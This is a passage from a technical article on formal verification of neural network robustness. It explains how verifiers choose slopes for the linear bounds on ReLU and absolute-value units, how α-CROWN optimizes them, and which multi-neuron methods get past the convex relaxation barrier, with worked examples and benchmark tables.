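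Other ways to reduce computation lose little or no precision. LeCates and Wu's program Luna first runs interval arithmetic through the whole network. If this fixes a neuron's phase, a narrower interval would not change its relaxation, so Luna back-substitutes only from the remaining neurons. It also skips back-substitution for the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN, on problems from the 2025 contest. Luna's bounds were as tight or tighter, and it was faster overall, but both programs also optimized their slopes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these shortcuts.

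## Choosing the slope of the lower line

Every slope α in the allowed range gives a sound lower line, so a bad choice cannot produce a false proof, but it can leave the bounds too loose to prove a true property. In the example network, DeepPoly's lower lines led to an upper bound of 40.1 on an output that never exceeds 26.1, and other slopes eliminate this error. Verifiers choose slopes either by a fixed rule that uses only the neuron's interval or by numerical optimization, which recalculates the final bound many times.

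### Fixed rules for ReLU

Four rules are common for an unfixed ReLU:

- **α = 0** gives the constant 0, which is exact while the neuron is inactive. The relaxed output can then never be negative.
- **α = 1** gives the line x, which is exact while the neuron is active. It keeps the full dependence on earlier layers, so terms can cancel.
- **α = u/(u − l)** makes the lower line parallel to the chord. Fast-Lin uses this slope, as did Wong and Kolter.
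- **Least area** means α = 1 or α = 0, whichever leaves the smaller area below the chord. DeepPoly and CROWN use this rule.

Parallel lines also suit verifiers that represent sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron by a linear formula plus error terms that range over [−1, 1]. A new error term shifts a line up or down without tilting it, so the ReLU must fit between two parallel lines, and the closest such pair has the chord's slope.

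For ReLU networks, CROWN and Fast-Lin differ only in the slope of the lower line, according to *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020). Zhang and colleagues present Fast-Lin as a special case of CROWN and report that adapting the lines to each neuron lets CROWN prove robustness for larger changes to the input.

### The least-area rule

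The vertical gap between two straight lines changes linearly. The area between them is therefore the width of the interval times the average of the gaps at its two ends. At x = l, the chord is 0 and the lower line is αl, so the gap is −αl. At x = u, the gap is u − αu. This gives

area = (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

The formula is linear in α, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If u is greater than −l, the area shrinks as α grows, and α = 1 is best. If u is smaller than −l, α = 0 is best. If the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, u².

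For an absolute-value unit, the gaps at the ends are −l(1 + α) and u(1 − α), so

area = (u − l)(u − l − α(u + l))/2.

The area is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l and at α = −1 if u is less than −l. Replacing the chord with the flat upper line adds the same amount to the area for every α, so the best slope does not change.

The table gives the areas of the relaxations on [−1, 7]. Each row pairs a ReLU slope with the Abs slope that follows from |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x, so the Abs area is twice the ReLU area.

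| ReLU slope | Area | Abs slope | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28 | −1 | 56 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| 7/8 (parallel) | 7 | 3/4 (parallel) | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Parallel lines leave an area of −lu for a ReLU, twice that of the triangle relaxation. The least-area rule never leaves a larger area, and it leaves a much smaller one when the interval is lopsided, as it is here.

The rule is close to arbitrary on nearly symmetric intervals. It gives the lower line x on [−5, 5.01] and the lower line 0 on [−5.01, 5], although the intervals are almost identical. When the interval is exactly symmetric, CROWN uses α = 1. For intervals of a given width, the rule gives the least guidance where the relaxation is loosest, because the chord's error is largest on symmetric intervals.

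### Why the least area may not give the best bound

Kern and colleagues note that most methods minimize this area, which is optimal for the single neuron but not necessarily for the network's output. Minimizing the area is the same as maximizing the average height of the line αx over the interval, which is α(u + l)/2. But the output bound depends on the worst case over the input region, which may lie where the line is far below the activation function.

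In the earlier example 2·ReLU(x) − x, with x in [−1, 7], only α = 1/2 gave the true minimum. None of the four rules would choose this slope, because the area between the upper and lower lines is four times the smallest possible.

In the example network, the ReLU pre-activations c₁ and c₂ have the intervals [−1, 7] and [−5, 7]. Both upper ends are farther from 0 than the lower ends, so the least-area rule gives slope 1 for both, the slopes that Shmuel and Katz use. To see the effect of other choices, let the slopes be α₁ and α₂. The upper bound on the output is then

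y ≤ 26.1 − α₁c₁ − 3α₂c₂.

Back-substitution replaces A₁ with v₁ + 1, A₂ with its lower line 0 and A₃ with its upper line 1, which gives

y ≤ 26.1 + α₁ + 9α₂ + (3α₂ − α₁)(v₁ + 1).

Since v₁ + 1 ranges over [0, 2], the last term contributes 2(3α₂ − α₁) if 3α₂ is greater than α₁, and nothing otherwise.

| α₁ | α₂ | Upper bound on y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 40.1 |
| 7/8 | 7/12 | 33.975 |
| 0 | 1 | 41.1 |
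| 1 | 0 | 27.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 26.1 |

The first row uses the least-area rule and the second uses the parallel rule. When both slopes are 0, the bound is exact because the lower lines no longer allow negative outputs.

The third row shows why choosing the slopes one at a time can fail. Lowering only α₁ from 1 to 0 makes the bound worse, although 0 is the right value for it once α₂ is also 0.

A slope of 1 is sometimes better than a slope of 0. If a later neuron computes ReLU(x) − x, the lower line x cancels the −x term and gives the true minimum of 0, while the lower line 0 gives a bound of −7 on the same interval.

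For the absolute-value unit A₃, the interval [−1, 1] is symmetric, and every slope leaves an area of 2. The choice still matters a great deal. The lower bound on y contains 9.625A₃, so a lower line with slope α gives

y ≥ 0.875v₁ + 0.725 + 9.625αv₂,

whose minimum over the square is −0.15 − 9.625|α|. Slope 0 gives the −0.15 found earlier, and slopes 1 and −1 both give −9.775.

### Optimizing the slopes

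α-CROWN replaces the rule with a search for good slopes. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues start from slopes set by a fast rule, find the output bound by back-substitution, and then calculate how the bound would change with each slope. Software for training networks can do this automatically, because back-substitution consists of the same kinds of operations as training. Each slope takes a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and any slope that leaves [0, 1] moves back to the nearest end. The process then repeats with the new slopes. The name α-CROWN came into use afterwards, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) mentions it as an informal label for the technique.

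If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound for a given set of slopes, the search is for

the maximum over α of the minimum over x of L(x, α).

The inner minimum is ordinary concretization and needs no search. (Xu and colleagues print the outer maximum as a minimum, which would look for the worst slopes.)

Every slope the search tries is in the allowed range, so the resulting bound is sound even if the search doesn't find the best slope. The verifier can therefore stop after any step and use the best bound so far.

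For example, the search for an upper bound on y can start with both slopes at 1 and use a step size of 0.05. At that point, the bound is 26.1 + 15α₂ − α₁, so the search should lower α₂ and raise α₁. The first step lowers α₂ to 0.25. It would raise α₁ to 1.05, but α₁ cannot exceed 1, so it stays at 1. The bound falls from 40.1 to 29.35.

Now 3α₂ is smaller than α₁, so the bound is 26.1 + α₁ + 9α₂ and both slopes should fall. The second step moves α₂ to 0 and α₁ to 0.95, giving a bound of 27.05. Another 19 steps bring α₁ to 0 and the bound to 26.1. Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps, although the initial update direction for α₁ is wrong. The bound is sound at every step.

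In a larger network, the slopes of successive layers multiply one another during back-substitution. LeCates and Wu describe the optimization as nonconvex, so the search can settle on slopes that no small step improves but that are not the best overall. They observed this when their program Luna and the older auto_LiRPA sometimes ended at different bounds on the same problem. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, the differences were most noticeable for two properties that require the network to separate outputs with very similar values. LeCates and Wu attribute these differences to small gradients, which make the search sensitive to implementation details.

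### Separate slopes for separate bounds

A neuron's lower line can have a different slope for each bound being computed. Suppose one output is ReLU(x) and another is ReLU(x) − x, with x in [−1, 7]. A shared slope α gives the lower bounds −α and −7(1 − α). The first is exact only for α = 0 and the second only for α = 1, so no shared slope makes both exact. Using α = 0 for the first bound and α = 1 for the second is sound because each bound is proved separately.

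The lower and upper bounds on a single output can also require different slopes. LeCates and Wu optimize the slopes for each bound in a separate run, which takes more computation but usually gives tighter bounds than sharing slopes between them.

If several properties share the same slopes, the slopes must be optimized for a single objective. Kern and colleagues use the total amount by which the bounds allow the properties to fail. In the example with two outputs, the sum of the lower bounds is −7 + 6α, so maximizing it gives α = 1. This makes the second bound exact and leaves the first at −1.

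### Improving the hidden intervals

The slopes of early neurons also affect the intervals of later ones, and through them the later chords. The example network shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a verifier breaks the ties for A₂ and A₃ by giving both the slope 1. Back-substitution then puts c₁ in [−6, 8] instead of [−1, 7], and c₂ in [−8, 12] instead of [−5, 7]. The table separates the effect of these wider intervals from the effect of the slope in the last pass, which starts at the output:

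| Abs slopes for the hidden intervals | Abs slopes for the output | Lower bound on y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −16.76 |
| 0 | 1 | −9.78 |
| 1 | 0 | −7.19 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.15 |

A linear program that used all three sides of every triangle but kept the wider intervals fixed would also stop at −7.19. The best slopes match the linear program's result only when both use the same intervals. An optimizer that also adjusts the slopes used to compute the intervals can do better. A linear program cannot easily do the same, because treating the intervals as unknowns would make its constraints nonlinear.

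Xu and colleagues attributed their method's success mainly to this. On one test problem, the linear program gave much tighter bounds than back-substitution with slopes set by a rule. After several gradient steps, back-substitution gave tighter bounds than that linear program. A new linear program built from the improved intervals was only slightly tighter still.

Luna optimizes only the output bound, so hidden intervals improve only when this helps the output. A step may loosen a hidden interval, which can leave more neurons unfixed and make later steps worse. LeCates and Wu therefore keep the tightest interval found so far. They calculate the gradients as if they had used the new, looser interval, because otherwise the slopes used to compute it would have no gradient and could never recover. They chose not to add the widths of the hidden intervals to the objective, because the tightest hidden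 interval does not always give the best output bound, and the two aims would need balancing for each network.

### Effect on verification time

In the original experiments, from 2020, Xu and colleagues tested their method on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. For each problem, the verifier had to prove that small changes to an image could not make the classifier choose one particular wrong class. When the bounds alone were too weak, the verifier split the problem into cases. The baseline, BaBSR, bounds each case with a linear program. The table shows average times in seconds, with a limit of an hour per problem. The first three columns are for the same network. "Batches" means that the verifier bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor.

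| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Wide network | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, slopes set by a rule | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimized slopes, no batches | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimized slopes and batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With slopes set by a rule, the batched verifier was slightly slower than the linear programs in every column, despite its fast hardware, because its bounds were so loose that splitting made little progress. Optimizing the slopes made each bound slower to compute but made the batched verifier 5 to 50 times faster overall. Part of the gain over BaBSR comes from the graphics processor, but the method was still significantly faster than BaBSR on a single processor core.

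Optimized slopes have since become standard. LeCates and Wu report that α-CROWN is the basis of the top two verifiers in both the 2024 and 2025 contests. In their own experiments, which used 20 gradient steps per problem, Luna took an average of 2.3 to 14.5 seconds per problem on a modern graphics processor, depending on the benchmark, for networks with up to 67 million parameters. Without the graphics processor, it failed to finish 30 of 200 problems on large image classifiers within five minutes.

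The same idea now applies outside ordinary ReLU networks. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use it for the products of two variables, qk, that occur in a transformer's attention layers. Two planes bound such a product from below. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the planes are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. The larger of the two is a tighter bound than either, but it is not linear. It can be written with a ReLU, however, as

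(−q − k − 1) + ReLU(2q + 2k).

Replacing the ReLU with α(2q + 2k) gives the first plane for α = 0, the second for α = 1, and a mixture for values in between. With α = 1/2, the bound is the constant −1, which is the exact minimum of qk, while either plane alone goes down to −3. Liu and colleagues tried a rule modeled on DeepPoly's and an α-CROWN-style search on 1,400 problems from language classification. They found clear improvements over the earlier method on most of them, especially with the search, though running times were longer.

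### Exact over a box, but still loose

Suppose a layer's pre-activations can take any combination of values within their intervals, so that the possible combinations form a box. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that the best slopes then give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of the layer's ReLUs.

This is easy to check one neuron at a time, because in a box each pre-activation can reach its worst value independently of the others. Take an unfixed ReLU with weight w:

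- If w is positive, the lowest value of w·ReLU(x) is 0. The lower line with α = 0 gives the same value.
- If w is negative, the lowest value is wu, at x = u. The chord meets the ReLU there, so it also gives wu.

A fixed neuron has no relaxation error. Adding the terms gives the exact minimum over the box. The same argument works for absolute values, whose minimum is also 0 and whose chord is exact at both ends.

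The output bound can still be loose because the actual pre-activations do not fill the box (the dependency problem). Chiu and colleagues call the resulting error geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, the error due to the lines themselves. α-CROWN has no functional loss over a box, but its geometric loss can be large.

In the example network, the exact minimum of y over the box [−1, 7] × [−5, 7] for (c₁, c₂) is −1.9, the same lower bound that interval arithmetic gave. The true minimum of y over the network's inputs is 12.1. Even the smallest possible box, [−2/3, 6] × [−4, 4], gives a lower bound of only 8.1, because c₁ reaches 6 and c₂ reaches 4 at different inputs.

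Back-substitution recovers some of this loss and is also the reason to optimize slopes. Over the box alone, the best slope for an unfixed ReLU with a positive weight is always 0. Another slope can be better only because the line's formula may cancel with other terms in earlier layers.

However, no choice of slopes can raise the lower bound of −0.15. The bound uses the chords of the two ReLUs and the upper line of A₂, and A₃ already has its best slope. No choice of slopes can tighten the hidden intervals either. The remaining gap comes from enclosing each neuron separately. This loss can be much greater when the input region is a ball instead of a box, the case Chiu and colleagues set out to improve.

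### Theory of tightness

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, attempts to directly analyze the gap between a verifier's bound and the true minimum, as a function of the network's weights, width and depth and the relaxation's parameters. Results about the best slopes do not give the size of this gap on a particular network. Tang's analysis covers methods that combine bounds from interval arithmetic and linear relaxation at each layer. It assumes that the activation function never decreases, which is true of ReLU but not of the absolute value.

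Tang's main conclusion is that tightness can depend heavily on the weights and shape of the trained network. This agrees with Wong and Kolter's experiments, where the same parallel slopes gave useful bounds on a network trained for them but worthless bounds on an ordinarily trained network. A fixed rule is therefore unlikely to be best for all networks. Tang describes the analysis as a first attempt, and it does not provide a way to choose slopes.

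### When to optimize

The computation needed for optimization is roughly proportional to the number of steps, because each step adds another full pass through the network. Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no steps. If the verifier also optimizes the hidden intervals, it has to recalculate them at each step and store separate slopes for every layer from which it starts a pass.

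It therefore makes sense for a verifier to start with a fixed rule and optimize the slope only if the first bound fails to prove the property. It can stop as soon as the bound passes 0, since a tighter bound would add nothing to the proof. Xu and colleagues do this, and also stop when the bound no longer improves. They allow up to 100 optimization steps for the original problem but only 10 for each case after a split, because there may then be thousands of bounds to compute.

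To use less computation, a verifier could try just two fixed rules, the least-area rule and setting all slopes to 0, and keep the better result for each bound. The second pass adds about one step of computation. In the example network, setting all slopes to 0 gives both the best lower bound, −0.15, and the exact upper bound, 26.1.

The size of the shortfall is a poor predictor of whether optimization will help. In the example, the upper bound was 14 too high, and better slopes removed the whole error. The lower bound misses 0 by only 0.15, but no number of optimization steps would close that gap.

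## What neuron-by-neuron relaxation cannot capture

Even with the best slopes, the example network's lower bound is −0.15, far below the true minimum of 12.1, because relaxing each neuron separately ignores how the neurons' values depend on one another.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues called the limit of neuron-by-neuron methods the convex relaxation barrier. They defined it as the lower bound from a linear program that includes all three sides of the triangle for every unfixed ReLU. Two smaller linear programs of the same kind give the interval for each hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN all enclose each neuron in a region at least as large as its triangle, so none of them can prove a higher lower bound.

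Dual methods face the same barrier. One of them starts from the original verification problem, with the true ReLUs instead of triangles, and assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each of its equations. Salman and colleagues proved that even this method's best possible bound equals the linear program's.

For the example network, the linear programs give c₁ and c₂ the intervals [−1, 7] and [−5, 7], as DeepPoly did, and the final program gives a minimum of −0.15 for y. This minimum occurs at v₁ = −1 and v₂ = 0, with A₁ = 0, A₂ = 5 and A₃ = 0. Then c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 7, the chords allow C₁ = 5.25 and C₂ = 7, and y = 26.1 − 5.25 − 21 = −0.15. In the real network, A₂ = 2 at this input, so c₁ = 2, c₂ = 4 and y = 12.1.

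The program is too loose in two ways here. It allows A₂ to be 5 while A₃ is 0, because it constrains each only by its range. It also allows C₁ to be 5.25 when c₁ is 5, because the chord is above the ReLU there.

In 2019 it was unclear how much the barrier mattered in practice, because solving two linear programs for every neuron is very slow. Salman and colleagues did it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The "errors found" column gives the share of test images for which an exact solver, limited to an hour, found an error within the region. The remaining columns give proven upper limits on the true share. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's.

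| Training | ε | Errors found | Exact solver | Full linear program | Fast method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The full linear program improved on the fast method by up to ten percentage points in these rows, but most of the gap remained. In the first row, it could not rule out errors on 26.41% of the images, although about half of those are certainly robust. In a second experiment, on ten digit images, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest region each method could prove safe. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the change the linear programs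 could rule out.

### Could a different network avoid the barrier?

The last row of the table suggests avoiding the problem by training the network so that the relaxation is tight on it. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that this cannot always work perfectly. They call an analysis precise if it finds the exact range of the output on every input box. Their counterexample is the function that returns the larger of two numbers.

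For p and q between 0 and 1, the maximum of p and q equals p + ReLU(q − p). The ReLU's pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], so the chord that bounds the ReLU from above is (q − p + 1)/2. Adding p gives an upper bound of (p + q + 1)/2 on the output. This bound reaches 1.5 at p = q = 1, although the maximum never exceeds 1.

Adding neurons or layers doesn't make the analysis precise. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so some point on the line p = q has a small neighborhood in which every ReLU either keeps its phase or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that, in this neighborhood, a single ReLU of q − p plus a linear term can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle analysis. This replacement is a shifted and rescaled version of the formula above, so its analysis is not precise either.

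For functions of one input, the limits are weaker:

- Interval arithmetic is precise on suitable networks for every piecewise-linear function that only rises or only falls. For |x|, however, an earlier proof shows that no ReLU network makes it precise.
- The triangle relaxation also covers every convex piecewise-linear function, including |x|.
- A relaxation that treats all the ReLUs in a layer jointly covers every piecewise-linear function of one input, using a single layer.

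These results concern exactness. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work showing that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network for which even interval arithmetic gives bounds within a chosen error. A smaller error requires a larger network, and in practice nobody knows how to train such networks well.

### Using a neuron's separate inputs

The triangle for ReLU(q − p) uses only the difference q − p. A verifier that also uses p and q separately can avoid this problem. Since q is at most 1, q − p is at most 1 − p, which is never negative, so ReLU(q − p) ≤ 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on p + ReLU(q − p).

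Tjandraatmadja and colleagues worked out all the inequalities of this kind. These inequalities still relax one neuron at a time, but as a function of its individual inputs instead of their weighted sum.

In the example network, c₁ = A₁ + A₂ − A₃ is at most A₁ + A₂, which is never negative, so C₁ ≤ A₁ + A₂. Using this in place of the chord for C₁ gives

y ≥ 26.1 − (A₁ + A₂) − (7/4)(c₂ + 5) = 0.75A₁ − 2.75A₂ + 8.75A₃ + 13.85.

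The minimum is still at A₁ = 0, A₂ = 5, A₃ = 0, but its value is now 0.1, which proves that y is positive.

The chord allowed C₁ = 5.25 at this point because c₁ = 5 is a mixture of one quarter −1 and three quarters 7. But c₁ can be 7 only if A₁ is 2, so any such mixture has A₁ = 1.5, but A₁ is 0 at this point. The point (0, 5, 0) is a corner of the box of possible values for (A₁, A₂, A₃), and a corner is not a mixture of other points in the box. A convex relaxation that includes all three inputs therefore has to give C₁ its true value of 5 there.

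In general, let tᵢ be the position of input i within its interval, from 0 where it contributes least to the pre-activation to 1 where it contributes most. Let rᵢ be the difference between its largest and smallest contributions. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I contribute their least and all others their most. If ℓ(I) is at least 0, but would become negative if one more input h also contributed its least, then

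ReLU(x) ≤ (the sum of rᵢtᵢ over I) + ℓ(I)·t_h.

For C₁, let I = {A₁, A₂} and h = A₃. Then ℓ(I) = 0, and the formula gives 2(A₁/2) + 5(A₂/5) = A₁ + A₂.

These inequalities, the two lower lines and the input intervals together describe the smallest convex region for an unfixed neuron whose inputs range over a box. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the triangle's upper bound can exceed this region's by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

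There may be exponentially many inequalities, but a verifier needs only the ones that its current solution violates. To find the most violated one, it sorts the inputs by tᵢ and adds them to I in that order until the next input, h, would make ℓ(I) negative. At the linear program's minimum in the example, t is 0 for A₁ and 1 for both A₂ and A₃. The procedure then finds C₁ ≤ A₁ + A₂ if it takes A₂ before A₃.

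### Joint constraints on several ReLUs

Another way past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which does this for groups of k ReLUs from the same layer.

Their example uses the two neurons R₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and R₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the discussion of back-substitution, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The chords gave an upper bound of 3 on R₁ + R₂, whose true maximum is 2. Each pre-activation can reach 2 or −2, but they cannot both do so at once. For k = 2, the method finds the constraint

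2R₁ + 2R₂ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2,

which simplifies to R₁ + R₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. This is at most 2, so the bound is now exact.

Since 2·ReLU(x) − x = |x|, the left side of the constraint is |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The two chords together allow this sum to be 4.

To find such constraints, k-ReLU first bounds every sum of the group's pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. These bounds define a region that is usually smaller than the box. k-ReLU then divides this region by phase into up to 2^k parts. The ReLUs are linear within each part, so the method can calculate the convex hull of the parts' union. The amount of computation grows exponentially with k, and Singh and colleagues calculated hulls directly only for groups of two or three. For larger groups, they combined the constraints from smaller subsets. PRIMA, a later method (2022), replaces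 exact convex hulls with faster approximations and also handles activation functions other than ReLU.

On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, groups of three reduced the volume of the output box from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁵. The box has ten dimensions, so each output's interval became only about eight times narrower on average.

The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. It compares both approaches with DeepPoly and with the barrier itself, the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU. The last row counts the images on which an attack failed, so no sound method could prove more. kPoly is the verifier built on k-ReLU, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took its results from the original paper.

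| Method | MNIST, 6 × 100 | MNIST, 9 × 200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 | 359 |
| Linear program with every triangle | 201 | 307 | 743 | 373 |
| Propagation with input constraints | 279 | 392 | 691 | 390 |
| Linear program with input constraints | 429 | 528 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
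| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

Propagation with input constraints keeps only one upper and one lower line per neuron, yet it proved more images robust than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested. It was also much faster, taking 57 seconds per image on the 9 × 200 network, compared with 2,825 for the triangle program. Still, hundreds of images on the fully connected networks were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

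kPoly's results on the fully connected networks do not come from joint constraints alone, because it also encoded one layer exactly with 0-or-1 variables. A smaller test isolates the joint constraints better. On the first 100 images for a small convolutional network, kPoly proved 20 robust when it relaxed each neuron separately and 35 when it used groups. Grouping neurons at random gave 34, so it hardly mattered which neurons were in the same group.

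### Joint bounds for a few selected neurons

Generating joint constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computation. In May 2026, Shmuel and Katz proposed partial multi-neuron relaxation, which generates them for only two or three neurons at a time and bounds the rest with ordinary lines. The method runs DeepPoly first and continues only if DeepPoly's bounds are too weak.

The first step is to select the neurons. Many verifiers already have a rule for choosing which neuron to split into cases. These rules are meant to find the neurons whose relaxation loses the most precision, and Shmuel and Katz adapted one of them. For each unfixed neuron, they calculate linear bounds on the output for each phase and combine them into a score that measures how wide a range of outputs the bounds allow. They pick the layer with the highest total score and then the highest-scoring neurons in it.

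The example network uses a simpler score, the width of each neuron's interval, which is 10 for A₂, 2 for A₃, 8 for C₁ and 12 for C₂. The second layer has the higher total, so the method selects C₁ and C₂.

The method then forms the joint bounds. For each neuron, it takes the amount by which the post-activation exceeds a line through the origin with the same slope as the neuron's upper or lower line. It then adds or subtracts these amounts across neurons. Two neurons have four sign combinations for each kind of line, which gives eight bounds in the example. The number of sign patterns grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

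The bound that matters here uses the slopes of the two chords:

(C₁ − (7/8)c₁) + (C₂ − (7/12)c₂) ≤ t.

The left side is fixed, and the method looks for the smallest t it can prove. The chords alone give t = 7/8 + 35/12, or about 3.79. To improve on this, it bounds the left side once for each combination of phases and keeps the weakest result, which then holds in every case. (It finds each bound by optimizing weights in a dual problem.) With A₁ in [0, 2], A₂ in [0, 5] and A₃ in [0, 1], the four maxima can be found by hand:

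| C₁ | C₂ | Maximum of the left side | (A₁, A₂, A₃) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Active | 3.54 | (0, 5, 0) |
| Active | Inactive | 3.04 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Inactive | Active | 0.83 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Inactive | Inactive | 2.63 | (0, 0, 1) |

So t is about 3.54, which is 0.25 less than the chords allow. The final step is a linear program that includes the joint bounds. Since C₁ + 3C₂ is (C₁ + C₂) + 2C₂, the program can use the joint bound once and the chord for C₂ twice. This raises the lower bound on y by 0.25, from −0.15 to 0.1, and the proof succeeds. The program also restores 0 as the lower bound for both ReLUs, which lowers the upper bound on y from 40.1 to 26.1. The paper's appendix prints the left side of the joint bound twice, with limits of 3.07 and 3.54, but only 3.54 fits the reported result.

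The constraint C₁ ≤ A₁ + A₂ also gave 0.1. This is the exact minimum of y when A₁, A₂ and A₃ can take any values in their box, so tightening the relaxation of the second layer alone cannot improve it. The rest of the gap to 12.1 comes from the first layer, where the relaxation still allows A₂ = 5 together with A₃ = 0.

A joint bound on the two absolute values would remove much more of the error. Since |2v₁ − 3v₂| is at most 2|v₁| + 3|v₂|, and |v₁| is at most 1, every input satisfies

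A₂ ≤ 2 + 3A₃.

Adding this inequality to DeepPoly's formula for y raises the lower bound on y from −0.15 to 7.725. If the verifier also uses the inequality to recalculate the hidden intervals, the upper bounds on c₁ and c₂ fall to 6 and 4, and the lower bound on y rises to 11.53.

Shmuel and Katz also ran a version of their method that generates joint bounds almost everywhere. In the example it produces twelve, including four for A₂ and A₃, but those four add nothing. One of them, A₂ − A₃ ≤ 5, already follows from the separate intervals. The true maximum of A₂ − A₃ is 4, and using 4 instead would have raised the bound on y to 2.475. The method cannot find the better inequality above, which needs a coefficient of 3, because it uses only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

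### Experiments with partial relaxation

Shmuel and Katz built their method into Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou used the new method only for its first round of bounds and DeepPoly for all later rounds. The table shows how many queries each version solved. A label such as 5 × 100 means five layers of 100 neurons each.

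| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Joint bounds for selected neurons | Joint bounds almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
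| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

(The paper's text gives DeepPoly 156 solved queries on the first four networks, but its table adds up to 174, which agrees with the total of 202.)

Selecting a few neurons clearly worked better here than using DeepPoly alone or joint bounds almost everywhere. But 65 of the 99 additional queries come from the 8 × 100 network, and all the queries for each of the last four networks concern the same image. Using joint bounds almost everywhere worked best on the network with products and softmax, where it solved all 36 queries but took 6,485 seconds on average. The new method was slower on many easy queries, because DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough for them.

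Two further tests help explain the gain. In one, Shmuel and Katz replaced their method with an earlier one that tightens bounds with linear programs but has no joint constraints. It solved only 194 queries, so the linear programs alone do not account for the improvement. In the other, they picked a layer and its neurons at random. This version solved 273 queries, still far more than DeepPoly, and did worse than the scoring rule on only two networks. On the 8 × 100 network, both solved 98 queries.

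None of the six networks had absolute-value units, so the worked example is the only evidence of how the method handles them. The largest network had 800 hidden neurons. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with kPoly, PRIMA or α,β-CROWN, and left that to future work.

### Domains other than boxes

All these methods build on an interval for each neuron, so they still start from a box. If the input region is a ball, the box around it includes many points outside the region. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the surface of the ball. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is a factor of 28.

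Suppose two ReLUs have pre-activations x₁ and x₂ that range over a disk of radius 1 around the origin. Each has the interval [−1, 1], and adding their chords gives

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The sum of the ReLUs is exactly (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2, and |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2 on the disk, so √2/2, or about 0.71, can replace the constant 1 in the bound. This lowers the bound's maximum over the disk from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum of the sum. With n ReLUs and a ball in n dimensions, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, or from 392 to 14 when n = 784.

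SDP-CROWN, a method from 2025, finds such improvements automatically using semidefinite programming (SDP), a type of convex optimization over matrices that can represent balls and ellipsoids. Earlier SDP-based verifiers gave tight bounds but became too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN uses SDP only to derive formulas for the lines, then propagates the lines in the usual way. At each layer, it encloses the pre-activations in both a box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid.

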